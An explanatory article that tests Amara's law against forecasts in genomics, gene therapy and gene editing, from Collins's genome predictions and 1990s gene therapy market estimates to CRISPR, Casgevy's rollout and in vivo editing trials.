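Prices have continued to fall. Illumina claimed $200 a genome as of 2024, according to Front Line Genomics, and in October 2026 the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) announced an upgrade that it says makes a $60 genome possible. Companies choose which expenses to count, so these figures are not directly comparable with NHGRI's. Patients pay more, because a clinical service also has to handle the sample and interpret the result. In August, Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-grade genome for $599. GEN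 wrote in 2021 that a $10 genome by 2030 was easy to anticipate. Getting there from $60 would require the price to halve about every year and a half. The cost of writing DNA has fallen much more slowly.

### Why cheap sequencing did not predict common diseases

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian expected researchers to find five to ten genes involved in diabetes, "and perhaps more". The guess was reasonable at the time, and John's test results depended on it. A gene variant that multiplies someone's risk by four or six is worth knowing about, and researchers can find it in a fairly small group of patients.

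From about 2005, researchers could check the guess with genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at hundreds of thousands of points. The studies found that hundreds of variants contribute to a disease such as diabetes, most of them very slightly. A variant that raises the risk by a tenth is almost no use for predicting whether a carrier will get the disease, and researchers may need tens of thousands of patients to detect it. Cheaper technology sped up the search, but the individual effects were still small. Researchers can combine many such variants into a polygenic risk score, but only after finding them and measuring their effects.

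### The forecasts for 2020, 2030 and 2040

Collins's forecasts for later decades appear in his slides, the essay with McKusick and Jegalian, and GEN's article. *Genetic predictions*, a news report by the British charity Progress Educational Trust, includes some of them in its account of a talk he gave in Lyon in the early 2000s, so he did not make them up in hindsight.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
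|---|---|---|
| Gene-based "designer drugs" coming on the market for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Largely missed; the best examples lower cholesterol |
| Molecular fingerprint for every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | Partly met; routine in some cancers |
| Genetic tests of drug response standard for many drugs | 2020 | Missed; standard for a few |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Missed; psychiatrists still rely on symptoms |
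| Genome sequence for under $1,000 | 2030 | Met more than ten years early |
| Genomics-based health care the norm | 2030 | Unlikely |
| Gene therapy and gene-based drugs for many diseases | 2030 | Arguable; so far mostly rare diseases and some cancers |
| Full computer model of a human cell replacing many experiments | 2030 | No full model yet |
| Average lifespan of 90 | 2030 | Almost certain to miss; about 79 in the United States |
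| Gene therapy and gene-based drugs for most diseases | 2040 | Too early to score |

GEN concluded that the predictions had been "fairly accurate overall", but some of its experts judged them generously. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who runs a sequencing company, said that the cancer forecast was more accurate than Collins probably realised, since doctors routinely choose drugs by the mutations in a tumour, though he acknowledged that the vision had not been fully achieved. The biologist Leonard Guarente, who co-founded a company that sells supplements, said that the forecast of a full catalogue of human ageing genes by 2030 was safe and on track, but he described a "handful" of genes with broad effects on lifespan in laboratory animals and other model organisms. Mary Relling, a pharmacist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, was stricter. Her hospital tests patients' genes before prescribing,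 but she said that such testing "remains relatively rare".

Collins's forecasts of the genome's effect on health were too high at ten years and still too high at twenty. The thirty-year forecasts come due in four years, and the one about lifespan would require a gain of about 11 years by then. If there is a crossover after which forecasts of the effect on health are too low, it comes too late for anyone to check yet.

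### Where sequencing has reached patients

The best evidence for Collins comes from cancer, though the benefits are often narrow. In *A genome story* he described Beverly Sotir, a non-smoker with advanced lung cancer that kept growing during chemotherapy. A genetic analysis of her tumour led her to a trial of crizotinib, and within six months some of her tumours had shrunk by more than half and others had disappeared. But crizotinib works in only about 5% of people with lung cancer, because the rest lack the genetic change it targets. Imatinib, the leukaemia drug that caused excitement in 2000, owes less to the project than people often assume, because biologists had identified its target years before anyone sequenced the genome.

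Prenatal testing may be the most widespread clinical use of the new sequencing machines, and it was not on any of Collins's lists. Since 2011 laboratories have sold a blood test that sequences fragments of placental DNA from the mother's bloodstream and counts them to look for Down syndrome and similar conditions. Obstetricians in many countries now offer it routinely. GEN noted another omission, the impact of genome editing on research. Unplanned uses like these are the best evidence from genomics for the second half of Amara's law. They also show why that half is hard to score, since there was no forecast to compare with the outcome.

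For rare diseases, diagnosis has advanced much further than treatment. Collins, Doudna and colleagues (2021) reported in *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics* that by 2021 researchers had found the genes responsible for more than 5,000 of them. In a pilot for England's 100,000 Genomes Project, sequencing diagnosed about a quarter of the patients with rare diseases. A diagnosis can end years of fruitless tests and help parents who are planning another child. A drug may take decades longer, and Collins and colleagues acknowledged that designing one for each disease "doesn't scale well" to thousands of disorders.

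Sequencing every baby at birth would bring genomics to everyone, including the healthy. England's Generation Study set out to sequence 100,000 newborns to look for treatable conditions, and in 2025 the British government said it wanted to sequence all newborns in England within ten years. The study is still research and universal sequencing is still a plan, although the sequencing itself costs less than many routine hospital tests.

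### The dispute over precision medicine

Precision medicine tailors prevention and treatment to the individual, especially to their genes. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) treated Collins's 1999 lecture as the field's founding document and went through it point by point. They noted that no one had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, whereas smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100. If the risk from smoking had not persuaded John, the hypothetical smoker in the lecture, to quit, a genetic test was unlikely to. A review of 18 studies found no evidence that telling people their genetic risks changes their behaviour.

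Joyner and Paneth argued that a genetic test has to improve on what doctors already know. For heart disease, gene scores added little to the usual risk factors. Trials of genetic dosing for the blood thinner warfarin showed no benefit. In a randomised trial, cancer patients whose doctors chose drugs by sequencing the tumour did no better than those on conventional treatment. By contrast, a single pill combining aspirin, a statin and a blood-pressure drug, the same for everyone, had proved effective. Joyner and Paneth found no impact of the genome project on life expectancy "or any other public health measure". They wanted research money to go to problems such as obesity, addiction and pandemic influenza.

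Life expectancy is a poor measure of research on rare diseases, because curing them barely changes it. It is still relevant to judging Collins's forecasts, since one of them was an average lifespan of 90.

In January 2019 Joyner and Paneth dismissed the new genetic drugs for cystic fibrosis as having modest effects at huge cost. That October US regulators approved Trikafta, a three-drug combination that is also hugely expensive but greatly improved patients' lung function in trials. In January 2021 Collins, Doudna and colleagues wrote that effective drugs were available for 90% of people with the disease. The genome project deserves only part of the credit, because Collins and others found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before the project began. It took thirty years to get from the gene to a drug that works for most patients.

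Drug-response testing has also done better since. In PREPARE, a European trial published in 2023, patients whose doctors had the results of a 12-gene test before prescribing suffered about 30% fewer serious side effects than other patients.

Risk scores are harder to judge. Collins, Doudna and colleagues agreed in 2021 that the scores needed more rigorous testing, including tests of whether using them improved patients' health. In BARCODE1, a British study published in 2025, doctors found cancer in 40% of the men who had a scan and biopsy after their scores put them in the top tenth for genetic risk of prostate cancer. The usual tests would have missed most of the more serious cases, so genetic scores can add to existing methods. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the screening saved lives, and many prostate cancers never cause harm.

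These results make it hard to agree with Joyner and Paneth that the foundations of precision medicine are unsound. They were right, though, that the transformation did not arrive when predicted, and its supporters have since moved the date back. In 2000 Collins expected it between 2015 and 2020. In March 2010 he said in HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* (2010) that most of the revolution was still 10 to 20 years away, and a year later NHGRI's plan put most improvements in the effectiveness of health care "beyond 2020". By 2021 the target was 2030, in Denny and Collins (2021), *Precision Medicine in 2030*.

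Between the forecasts Collins made in 2000 and 2010, the middle of the expected range slipped by seven and a half years, from mid-2017 to 2025. If the date kept slipping at that rate, the revolution would arrive in about 2070, though two forecasts are very little to extrapolate from.

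## Did gene therapy follow the pattern?

Gene therapy is a better test of Amara's law than the genome project, because its forecasters in the 1990s named diseases, years and sums of money, and their deadlines have passed. Even earlier, in 1978, the biologist David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, wrote that doctors might try putting a normal gene into a patient's bone marrow cells "within the next five years", in a passage reprinted in *A Look to Future Directions in Gene Therapy Research for Monogenic Diseases*. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this in 1980 on two patients with an inherited blood disease. He did not have his university's permission, and the treatment did not work. The first approved trial began in 1990, seven years after Baltimore's date.

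### The first approved trial

On 14 September 1990, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva more than a billion of her own white blood cells. She had inherited ADA deficiency, the lack of an enzyme that immune cells need, and could not fight off ordinary infections. Ten days earlier the team had taken T cells, a type of white blood cell, from her blood and used a disabled mouse virus to add a working copy of the ADA gene to them.

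Four years later she came to Congress for a hearing, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Gene Therapy* (1994). By then she was in third grade at a public school. The chairman called her "living proof that a miracle has occurred", but nobody could tell how much the new gene had contributed, because only one other child had received the same treatment and there was no comparison group. She had fewer infections than before, but she was still having weekly injections of the missing enzyme, which her father believed had saved her life.

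Expectations far exceeded these results. *How do you define a human being?* (Highfield, 1991), a newspaper profile of the trial's leader, French Anderson, described an advance that promised to change medicine "in the Nineties". Kenneth Culver, another of Ashanthi's doctors, told the committee that gene therapy might be the greatest source of savings in health care over the next 10 to 20 years. Jeffrey Swarz, an investment bank analyst, thought gene therapy companies could earn billions of dollars within ten years. But *Expectations and Beliefs in Science Communication* (Meyer, 2016) compared British, Danish and German writing from the early 1990s and found much more optimism in some countries than in others.

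### The forecasts and the outcomes

Two market research firms made forecasts precise enough to check against what happened. The Pharma Letter reported Frost & Sullivan's in *Gene Therapy Market "Will Emerge in 1997"* (1994) and Technology Catalysts' in *Gene Therapy Prospects Strong, Says Tech Catalysts Study* (1995). Most of the approval dates below come from Citeline's *Gene, Cell, & RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026), an industry survey, and the sales figures come from companies' accounts.

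| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First product on the market | 1997–98 | China in 2004, Europe in 2012, United States in 2015 |
| Treatment for some brain tumours | 1997 | Japan in 2021 |
| Treatment for melanoma | 2000 | 2015 |
| Treatment for leukaemia | 2000 | 2017 |
| Treatment for bladder cancer | 2000 | 2022 |
| Treatments for kidney, breast, colorectal, liver, prostate, ovarian and lung cancer | 2000 | No product specifically for any of them |
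| Yearly sales of $2.6 billion | 2000 | No sales; reached in about 2021 |
| Yearly sales of $7 billion to $28 billion | 2000 | No sales; about $7 billion in 2024 |
| Yearly sales of almost $50 billion | 2010 | Very small; still only about $7 billion in 2024 |

All of these forecasts were too high, and the longest-range one was no more accurate than the rest. Technology Catalysts called its figures for 2000 and 2010 conservative. It made the 2010 forecast 15 years ahead, the horizon at which Ridley thinks people get it about right. Even compared with the actual figure for 2024, that forecast was about seven times too high. Adjusting for inflation would make the error larger.

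The forecasters also overlooked competition from other kinds of medicine. Technology Catalysts expected HIV to be the largest market, followed by multiple sclerosis and inherited high cholesterol, and expected cystic fibrosis to be another major source of revenue. From 1996, combinations of pills made HIV a manageable infection, and people with cystic fibrosis eventually got Trikafta, also a pill. No gene therapy on Citeline's list treats any of the four diseases. A forecaster could have correctly predicted how fast gene therapy would improve and still overestimated its sales, because patients had other drugs to take.

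### The review of 1995

Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, was worried enough by such claims to ask a panel of scientists to review the field. The panel published its findings in December 1995 as *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995). By June of that year, regulators had approved 106 trials and researchers had put genes into 597 people. NIH was spending about $200 million a year, and companies were spending more. The panel concluded that no trial had definitively shown that gene therapy worked. Most trials were small and had no controls, and few were designed well enough to show why a treatment had failed.

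Orkin and Motulsky blamed researchers and their sponsors for "overselling" their results. They worried that people with cystic fibrosis might neglect their lung care while waiting for a cure, and that couples at risk of having a sick child might count on a treatment that didn't exist.

The panel made the best forecast of the decade, in part because it didn't give a date. It saw "extraordinary potential, in the long-term" but said it could not predict when patients would benefit. It compared gene therapy to bone marrow and organ transplants, which had needed more than two decades of development, with frequent failures. Anyone who applied that timescale from 1990 would have expected gene therapy to start working some time after 2010, which is about what happened.

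Drug companies kept investing in gene therapy as criticism grew. Time's *Has Gene Therapy Stalled?*, written at the time, listed takeovers and large investments made despite the lack of clinical results. French Anderson's company sold for $325 million in 1995, according to California Healthline's *What Gene Therapy's Advances Look Like Through Lens Of Scientist*.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the leukaemias

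By the middle of 1999 the mood had improved. Varmus told the American Society of Gene Therapy that researchers had responded to the review with more basic research and more restraint, Strickland reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld Today. The society's president, James Wilson of the University of Pennsylvania, predicted in an interview in Smaglik's *Genomes and Gene Therapy* that the field would soon have some clinical successes.

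That September Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in a trial at Wilson's institute. He had a mild form of OTC deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, which he controlled with diet and drugs. The trial tested safety and was not expected to benefit him. Doctors infused an adenovirus, a relative of the adenoviruses that cause colds, into the artery leading to his liver. It set off a massive immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days later. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had not followed its own rules on who could take part and had failed to report earlier side effects properly.

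Wilson's forecast came true within a year, in Paris. Doctors there reported in 2000 that they had restored the immune systems of baby boys with SCID-X1, an inherited immune deficiency related to Ashanthi's. But five of the 20 patients treated in Paris and London then developed leukaemia, according to *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine*, and one of them died. A sixth case appeared 15 years later.

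After the second leukaemia, the FDA suspended about 30 US trials that used the same kind of virus. These were only about 15% of the trials under way, so *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, a review article, overstates the effect when it describes these events as bringing gene therapy to a halt. But investors and large drug companies did retreat, and for most of the next decade university hospitals and charities did much of the work.

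### Why delivery was so hard

The main obstacle, which Culver identified in 1994, was that nobody had a good way to get a gene into the right tissue. As a result, there were only seven approved gene therapy experiments for genetic diseases at the time, even though researchers had isolated more than 4,000 human genes.

A treatment has to get the gene into enough of the right cells and keep it working at about the right strength for years, without provoking the immune system or damaging the patient's DNA. The viruses used to deliver genes in the 1990s could each do only part of this. Adenoviruses entered many kinds of cell efficiently, but the immune system attacked them and the effect soon faded. Mouse retroviruses had a lasting effect because they spliced the gene permanently into the cell's DNA, but they worked only in dividing cells and inserted the gene at unpredictable places. In the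 SCID-X1 trials, the virus sometimes inserted itself near a gene called *LMO2* and switched it on, which made the cell multiply out of control and caused cancer.

The number of cells that need the gene depends on the disease. ADA deficiency was an attractive first target because some healthy people have only a tenth of the usual enzyme activity, so correcting one T cell in ten might be enough. But T cells eventually die, so a lasting cure would require changing the bone marrow stem cells that produce them. In the early 1990s, researchers could get a gene into fewer than 1% of those stem cells. Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which wastes the muscles of boys, is among the hardest targets. A researcher explained in The Scientist's *Q&A* that a treatment has to reach a large share of the cells in all the skeletal muscles and the heart.

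Orkin and Motulsky had asked for viruses that could enter nondividing cells, and for others that would last without inserting themselves into the patient's DNA. Researchers eventually produced both. Lentiviral vectors, stripped-down relatives of HIV, can alter blood stem cells efficiently, and their designers removed the powerful switch that had turned on *LMO2*. Adeno-associated virus, or AAV, causes no known disease and mostly leaves its gene in the cell's nucleus, separate from the patient's DNA, where it can work for years if the cell doesn't divide.

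AAV also has limits. It can carry only about 4,700 letters of DNA, less than half the length of the coding sequence that boys with Duchenne need, so they receive a shortened version. Patients usually develop antibodies that rule out a second dose. Doses also vary widely between treatments. Luxturna, a treatment for inherited blindness, requires about 150 billion virus particles per eye. Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne, requires about 133 trillion per kilogram of body weight, so a boy weighing 50 kilograms receives about 44,000 times as much virus as an eye does, and much of it ends up in his liver.

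### The treatments that arrived

Glybera, the first gene therapy approved in Europe, was a commercial failure. It used AAV to treat a very rare inability to break down fat in the blood. Regulators approved it in 2012, but it cost about a million euros, had only one paying patient, and left the market in 2017.

Later products did much better. The US approved Luxturna in 2017. Before that, eight-year-old Corey Haas, one of the first children to receive it, found that he could see the sun and a hot-air balloon on a trip to the zoo four days after his treatment. Zolgensma followed in 2019 for spinal muscular atrophy, whose severe form usually kills babies or leaves them on a ventilator before the age of two. In its main trial, 20 of 22 babies were alive and breathing without permanent help at 14 months, compared with about a quarter of untreated babies. European regulators approved Strimvelis,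 a stem cell treatment for children with Ashanthi's disease, in 2016, 26 years after her first infusion.

CAR-T cell therapies descend directly from her trial. As in 1990, doctors remove the patient's T cells and use a virus to add a gene, but this gene makes a receptor that recognises cancer cells. Kymriah became the first approved CAR-T therapy in 2017. In its main trial, 81% of children and young adults whose leukaemia had resisted other treatment went into remission within three months.

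Citeline counted 46 approved gene therapies worldwide in July 2026, although its list names only 45. Regulators approved 39 of those in 2017 or later, and 16 are CAR-T therapies. Citeline counts RNA drugs, some of which silence genes, separately. Since July, the FDA has approved two more gene therapies, both from Ultragenyx. The first treats a glycogen storage disease (Jensen, *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*, 2026). The second treats Sanfilippo syndrome type A and costs $3.9 million (pharmaphorum, *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy*, 2026).

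The list is subject to survivorship bias. It leaves out Glybera and Beqvez, a haemophilia treatment that Pfizer dropped within a year of its US approval. But it still includes Roctavian, another haemophilia treatment, which BioMarin has withdrawn after poor sales.

### Has the second half of the law come true?

For some patients, gene therapy now does what its founders hoped. In April 2026, the FDA approved Regeneron's Otarmeni for children born deaf because of faults in a single gene. In trial results published in 2025, nine of 12 children gained enough hearing to meet the trial's goal. A single treatment that lets a deaf child hear would have seemed extraordinary to most people in 2003.

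But this form of deafness affects only about 50 babies a year in the United States, and most of the other inherited diseases on Citeline's list are also rare. About 200 American babies a year are born with the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, and saving all of them would prevent fewer than one in 10,000 of the country's deaths. Doctors have given Zolgensma to more than 4,000 children worldwide and CAR-T therapies to tens of thousands of people with cancer. Orkin and Motulsky expected companies to turn to common diseases once gene therapy had worked for rare ones, but apart from cancer, this has barely happened.

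Adoption has also been slow where treatments exist. *Gene Therapy*, an overview of the field by the trade publication BioPharma Dive, says that only a few products have seen strong adoption, even when insurers cover them. Bluebird Bio, once a leading company, left Europe in 2021 because governments there would not make large upfront payments. By September 2022 its shares had lost more than 94% of their peak value, and private investors later bought the company. In August, Jensen (2026) reported in *PTC takes a chance on Sangamo's Fabry disease gene therapy* that a rival had bought a promising treatment from Sangamo, a bankrupt pioneer.

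Safety also remains a problem. In 2025 two teenage boys with Duchenne died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys. The FDA asked Sarepta, which makes the drug, to stop all shipments, and the company at first refused. Doctors in the United States may now give it only to patients who can still walk. Elevidys brought in over $800 million in 2024 despite missing the main goal of its largest trial, so sales can be a poor measure of a treatment's effect on health. In November 2026 Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients treated with Zolgensma (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). The reports don't prove that the treatment caused the tumours, because a few among several thousand children would develop tumours anyway.

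Some forecasts did turn out too low, but they were made during the slump. *Gene therapy*, a review in the BMJ at the end of the 1990s, recalled that many pundits had declared the field dead or dismissed it as little more than a research tool. In about 2016, after Glybera's failure, Visiongain published *Gene Therapies Market Will Generate $204m In 2020*. Sales of Zolgensma alone reached $920 million in 2020, more than four times the forecast for the whole market.

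Visiongain's error is the opposite of what Amara's law would lead us to expect. Its forecast, for only about four years ahead, was much too low, while the 15-year forecast from 1995 was much too high. The error fits better with the idea that people make underestimates during slumps, whatever the horizon, though a single low forecast is too little evidence to be sure.

### What newspapers expected from 2020 to 2023

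If disappointment made people permanently more cautious, the press should have become more careful after 2000. *Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of this by comparing 176 articles from six British and American newspapers, published between January 2020 and April 2023, with the promises made at the White House in June 2000. It groups the findings under safety and effectiveness, profit, and access.

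The coverage was overwhelmingly positive. Articles mentioned the death in 1999 and the failed trials, but usually as obstacles that scientists had since overcome. Business articles focused on investors' returns, though Bluebird was already in trouble. Only access to treatment drew much criticism. The New York Times followed two families, each with two daughters who had sickle cell disease. One family's daughters got into trials and were living normal lives, while the other's were still waiting. Hilberg and colleagues found that articles about the science or the business rarely mentioned problems with access. They suggest that the press had entered a second round of hype without the sober phase that the hype cycle predicts.

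The study compared recent journalism with politicians' and scientists' speeches from 2000. It had no sample of articles from that year, so it can't show whether newspapers had become more or less optimistic. Some of the optimism was justified. In April 2021 USA Today reported experts' hopes that gene therapies could be available "within the next few years" for sickle cell disease, Huntington's, ALS, Parkinson's and some forms of heart disease. Gene therapies for sickle cell disease followed in December 2023, including Casgevy, the first medicine made with CRISPR. For the other four, no gene therapy of the kind Citeline counts had reached the market by the summer of 2026.

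Researchers are hopeful too. In a survey cited by Hilberg and colleagues, 1,430 scientists working on rare diseases expected genetic therapies to be the standard of care for rare genetic diseases before 2036. Since 2016, regulators have approved gene therapies for about 17 inherited diseases, counting the two approvals of August and September. At that pace, they will approve therapies for about 17 more by 2036, out of more than 5,000 inherited diseases whose genes are known.

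## Is gene editing following the pattern?

In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues published a paper in *Science* that turned part of a bacterial immune system into the editing tool CRISPR. British regulators approved the first CRISPR medicine, Casgevy, in November 2023, less than eleven and a half years later. Gene therapy took 25 years to go from its first approved trial to its first US approval, so CRISPR looks very fast.

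Progress in gene editing looks slower when measured from before CRISPR. In 1996 researchers described zinc-finger nucleases, engineered proteins that also cut DNA at a chosen place, and in 2009 Sangamo began testing T cells edited with them in people with HIV. Regulators approved the first gene-editing medicine in 2023, 27 years after the nucleases were described. The older tools worked, but researchers had to engineer a new protein for every target, while with CRISPR they only have to order a new guide molecule.

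Casgevy also depended on work unrelated to CRISPR. Before birth, babies make fetal haemoglobin, which the sickle cell mutation doesn't affect, but production mostly stops in infancy. In 2008 a team led by Stuart Orkin, who had co-chaired the 1995 review of gene therapy, showed that the gene *BCL11A* helps to shut it down. That gave gene editing researchers a target, and hospitals had already learned from decades of bone marrow transplants how to replace a patient's blood stem cells. The eleven years Casgevy took are therefore a poor guide to how long treatments will take for diseases where nobody knows which gene to edit or how to reach the right cells.

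### Cutting, base editing and prime editing

In the original method, the protein Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA. The cell rejoins the ends but often adds or loses a few letters, which usually disables the gene. Correcting a gene is harder, because the cell has to copy a template that researchers supply, and many kinds of cell rarely do so. Cas9 can also cut at similar sequences elsewhere in the genome.

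Base editing, which David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2016, changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. A weakened Cas9 carries an enzyme to the target, and the enzyme chemically converts one letter into another. The standard base editors can turn C into T or A into G, and make the matching changes on the opposite strand. They can't reverse the sickle cell mutation, which puts a T where there should be an A.

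Liu's laboratory followed with prime editing in 2019. In this method the guide molecule also carries a template, which an enzyme attached to Cas9 copies into the DNA. Prime editing can make any single-letter change and insert or delete short sequences, but the machinery is bulkier and harder to deliver. In 2025 Prime Medicine reported encouraging results from the first patient to receive prime-edited cells, who had an inherited immune deficiency. At the same time, the company said it would stop developing the treatment itself. The disease is very rare, so even an effective treatment could be a poor investment.

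### Forecasts from CRISPR's first years

Scientists and companies made plenty of dated forecasts about CRISPR between 2013 and 2020. These are some of the better known:

| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu You's team in China will give a patient CRISPR-edited cells | July 2016 | August 2016 | October 2016 |
| Editas will start a trial of CRISPR for an inherited form of blindness | 2015 | 2017 | First patient in early 2020 |
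| Denis Rebrikov may implant edited embryos, if Russian authorities agree | June 2019 | End of 2019 | Did not happen |
| DuPont expects CRISPR-edited plants on dinner plates | 2015 | 2020 | September 2021, in Japan, from another company |
| Doudna expects clinical use, with trials and "possibly even approved therapies" | 2015 | 2025 | Trials from 2016, approval in 2023 |
| Andrea Crisanti expects no wild tests of gene-drive mosquitoes for at least 5 to 10 years | 2018 | 2023–28 at the earliest | None so far |
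| The US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation aim for trials in the US and Africa of gene-based cures for sickle cell disease and HIV | 2019 | 2026–29 | Too early to score |

These forecasts appear to fit Amara's pattern. Those for the next five years were too optimistic, and Doudna's ten-year forecast came true about two years early. But these are the forecasts people remember, and a systematic collection might look different. The short-term forecasts also came mostly from people describing their own projects. Doudna's was much safer because it covered the whole field, so only one team had to win an approval for her to be right.

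Editas's CRISPR treatment eventually reached patients' eyes, but the company stopped enrolling people in November 2022 after only three of 14 had a clinically meaningful improvement in vision. Anyone who had expected it to be the first CRISPR medicine would have been wrong about the product as well as the date.

The first gene-edited babies were born sooner than most scientists wanted. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Less than three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov's plan to produce edited babies came to nothing,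 and embryo editing has not become a medical service anywhere. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

Some forecasts went much further than preventing disease. In a book published after his death in 2018, the physicist Stephen Hawking was sure that people would discover how to modify intelligence "during this century". There are 74 years left for that forecast to come true. The genome-wide studies suggest that it will be difficult, because intelligence, like diabetes, depends on a great many variants with very small effects.

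### Casgevy, from approval to patients

Casgevy treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia, another inherited disorder of haemoglobin. Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells it and shares the profits with its partner, CRISPR Therapeutics. Treatment has four steps:

1. **Cell collection.** The patient takes a drug that drives stem cells out of the bone marrow, and a machine filters them from the blood. People with sickle cell disease often need more than one round.
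2. **Editing.** A factory uses CRISPR to cut a stretch of DNA that boosts *BCL11A* in developing red cells, so that they go back to making fetal haemoglobin. The sickle cell mutation itself stays where it was.
3. **Chemotherapy.** The patient returns to hospital for a drug that kills the stem cells still in the marrow, to make room for the edited ones.
4. **Infusion.** Doctors return the edited cells through a vein, and the patient stays in hospital for several weeks while they settle in the marrow and begin to make blood.

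Casgevy works very well. In the main sickle cell trial, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. But treatment can take nearly 12 months, and the chemotherapy can cause infertility, which has put off some patients, according to BioPharma Dive (2026). Each patient also needs a separately manufactured batch, and only specialised hospitals can give the treatment. The US list price is $2.2 million, but money may not be the main obstacle there, since about 90% of American patients had reimbursed access by the end of 2025, according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2026).

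For more than seven months after the British approval, nobody received Casgevy outside a trial. By the middle of October 2024 hospitals had collected cells from only about 40 patients, according to CRISPR Therapeutics (2024). A year later the total had risen to about 165, but just 39 people had received their edited cells by the end of September 2025, CRISPR Therapeutics (2025) reported. Use has since grown quickly:

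| Period | Patients infused | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | $10 million |
| January–September 2025 | 34 | $62 million |
| October–December 2025 | 30 | $54 million |
| January–March 2026 | Not published | $43 million |
| April–June 2026 | Not published | $76 million |
| July–September 2026 | About 55, estimated from sales | $99 million |

The first two sales figures for 2026 come from CRISPR Therapeutics' quarterly statements, the second from its August update (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026). The third comes from Vertex's earnings call, as reported in *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026). Wilder also reports about 200 infusions for that quarter alone. At the 2025 average of roughly $1.8 million per patient, 200 infusions would have brought in about $360 million, so the number is probably the total since launch. The sales figures imply a total of about 190.

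In February 2026 Tyler Van Buren, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, thought Casgevy could bring in $227 million over the year. It brought in $218 million in the first nine months. Unless sales fall below $9 million in the last quarter, his forecast will be too low, and if they hold steady, the year's total will be about 40% above it. Under Amara's law, a forecast over such a short period should be too high.

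Van Buren sensibly worked from the number of patients who had already started cell collection. The number starting the process each year was also rising, from 109 in 2024 to 301 in 2025 by Vertex's count, and the total since launch had passed 750 by the autumn of 2026. But one year of being wrong doesn't establish that a forecaster is biased. A few months earlier, Casgevy's sales of $17 million for the third quarter of 2025 had fallen short of analysts' expectations.

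Sales can exceed forecasts even when very few patients are treated. CRISPR Therapeutics estimated that more than 60,000 people aged 12 or over were eligible in the countries that had approved Casgevy by May 2026. About 200 infusions would reach 0.3% of them. The FDA has since extended its approval to children as young as two, which adds about 5,500 potential patients.

The early figures also give almost no indication of how far use will spread, as Sandberg and colleagues would expect. At the current pace of about 220 patients a year, treating half of those 60,000 people would take about 135 years, but it would take only about six if the number treated doubled every year. Which estimate is closer depends on hospital beds, factory capacity and patients' willingness to have chemotherapy, none of which sales figures measure.

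#### A second edited treatment for sickle cell disease

Casgevy may soon have a competitor. In November 2026 Beam Therapeutics announced that its base-edited treatment, risto-cel, had succeeded in a pivotal trial, the kind a company bases its application for approval on. Gardner (2026), in *Beam’s base editing therapy for sickle cell hits goal in pivotal trial*, calls this the first positive late-stage result for base editing. The treatment helped free patients from severe bouts of pain. Beam could apply to the FDA by the end of the year, about ten years after the first paper on base editing.

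The trial had no comparison group, which matters less than usual because severe crises rarely stop on their own in people who have them often. Like Casgevy, risto-cel raises fetal haemoglobin, but it does so by changing single DNA letters near the genes that make it, which avoids the double-strand cuts that Casgevy requires. Patients still need chemotherapy, which probably caused the lung failure that killed one participant in 2024. The more precise edit therefore does little for people who have refused Casgevy because of the weeks in hospital or the risk of infertility.

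### Editing inside the body

In vivo editing would remove most of those steps. Doctors infuse tiny fat droplets, called lipid nanoparticles, that carry the instructions for making the editor, and the liver takes them up. This requires no chemotherapy and no separate batch for each patient. The drawback is that nobody can inspect the edited cells before they are in the patient's body.

The most advanced treatment of this kind is Intellia Therapeutics' lonvo-z, for hereditary angioedema, a rare disease that causes sudden swelling and can kill by blocking the airway. A single infusion disables *KLKB1*, a liver gene for a protein that helps trigger the attacks. In the phase 3 trial, reported in *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran*, Cohn, Gurugama, Longhurst and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients aged 16 or over to lonvo-z or a placebo in a two-to-one ratio. Neither patients nor doctors knew who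 had received which.

From week 5 to week 28, patients on lonvo-z had 0.26 attacks a month, against 2.10 for those on placebo, a reduction of 87%. Because the trial was randomised and the difference was so large, this is strong evidence that the treatment works. Cohn and colleagues also reported no serious side effects among the trial's 80 patients, but the evidence of safety is much weaker because only about 53 of them received the drug. A side effect that occurs in one patient in a hundred would more likely than not have been absent from a group that small.

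Lonvo-z will also face competition. Lanadelumab, an antibody that patients inject every two weeks, cut attacks by 87% in its own main trial. The two trials enrolled different patients, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the match suggests that lonvo-z's main attraction is replacing years of injections with one infusion. Some patients will want that, while others may prefer a drug they can stop taking.

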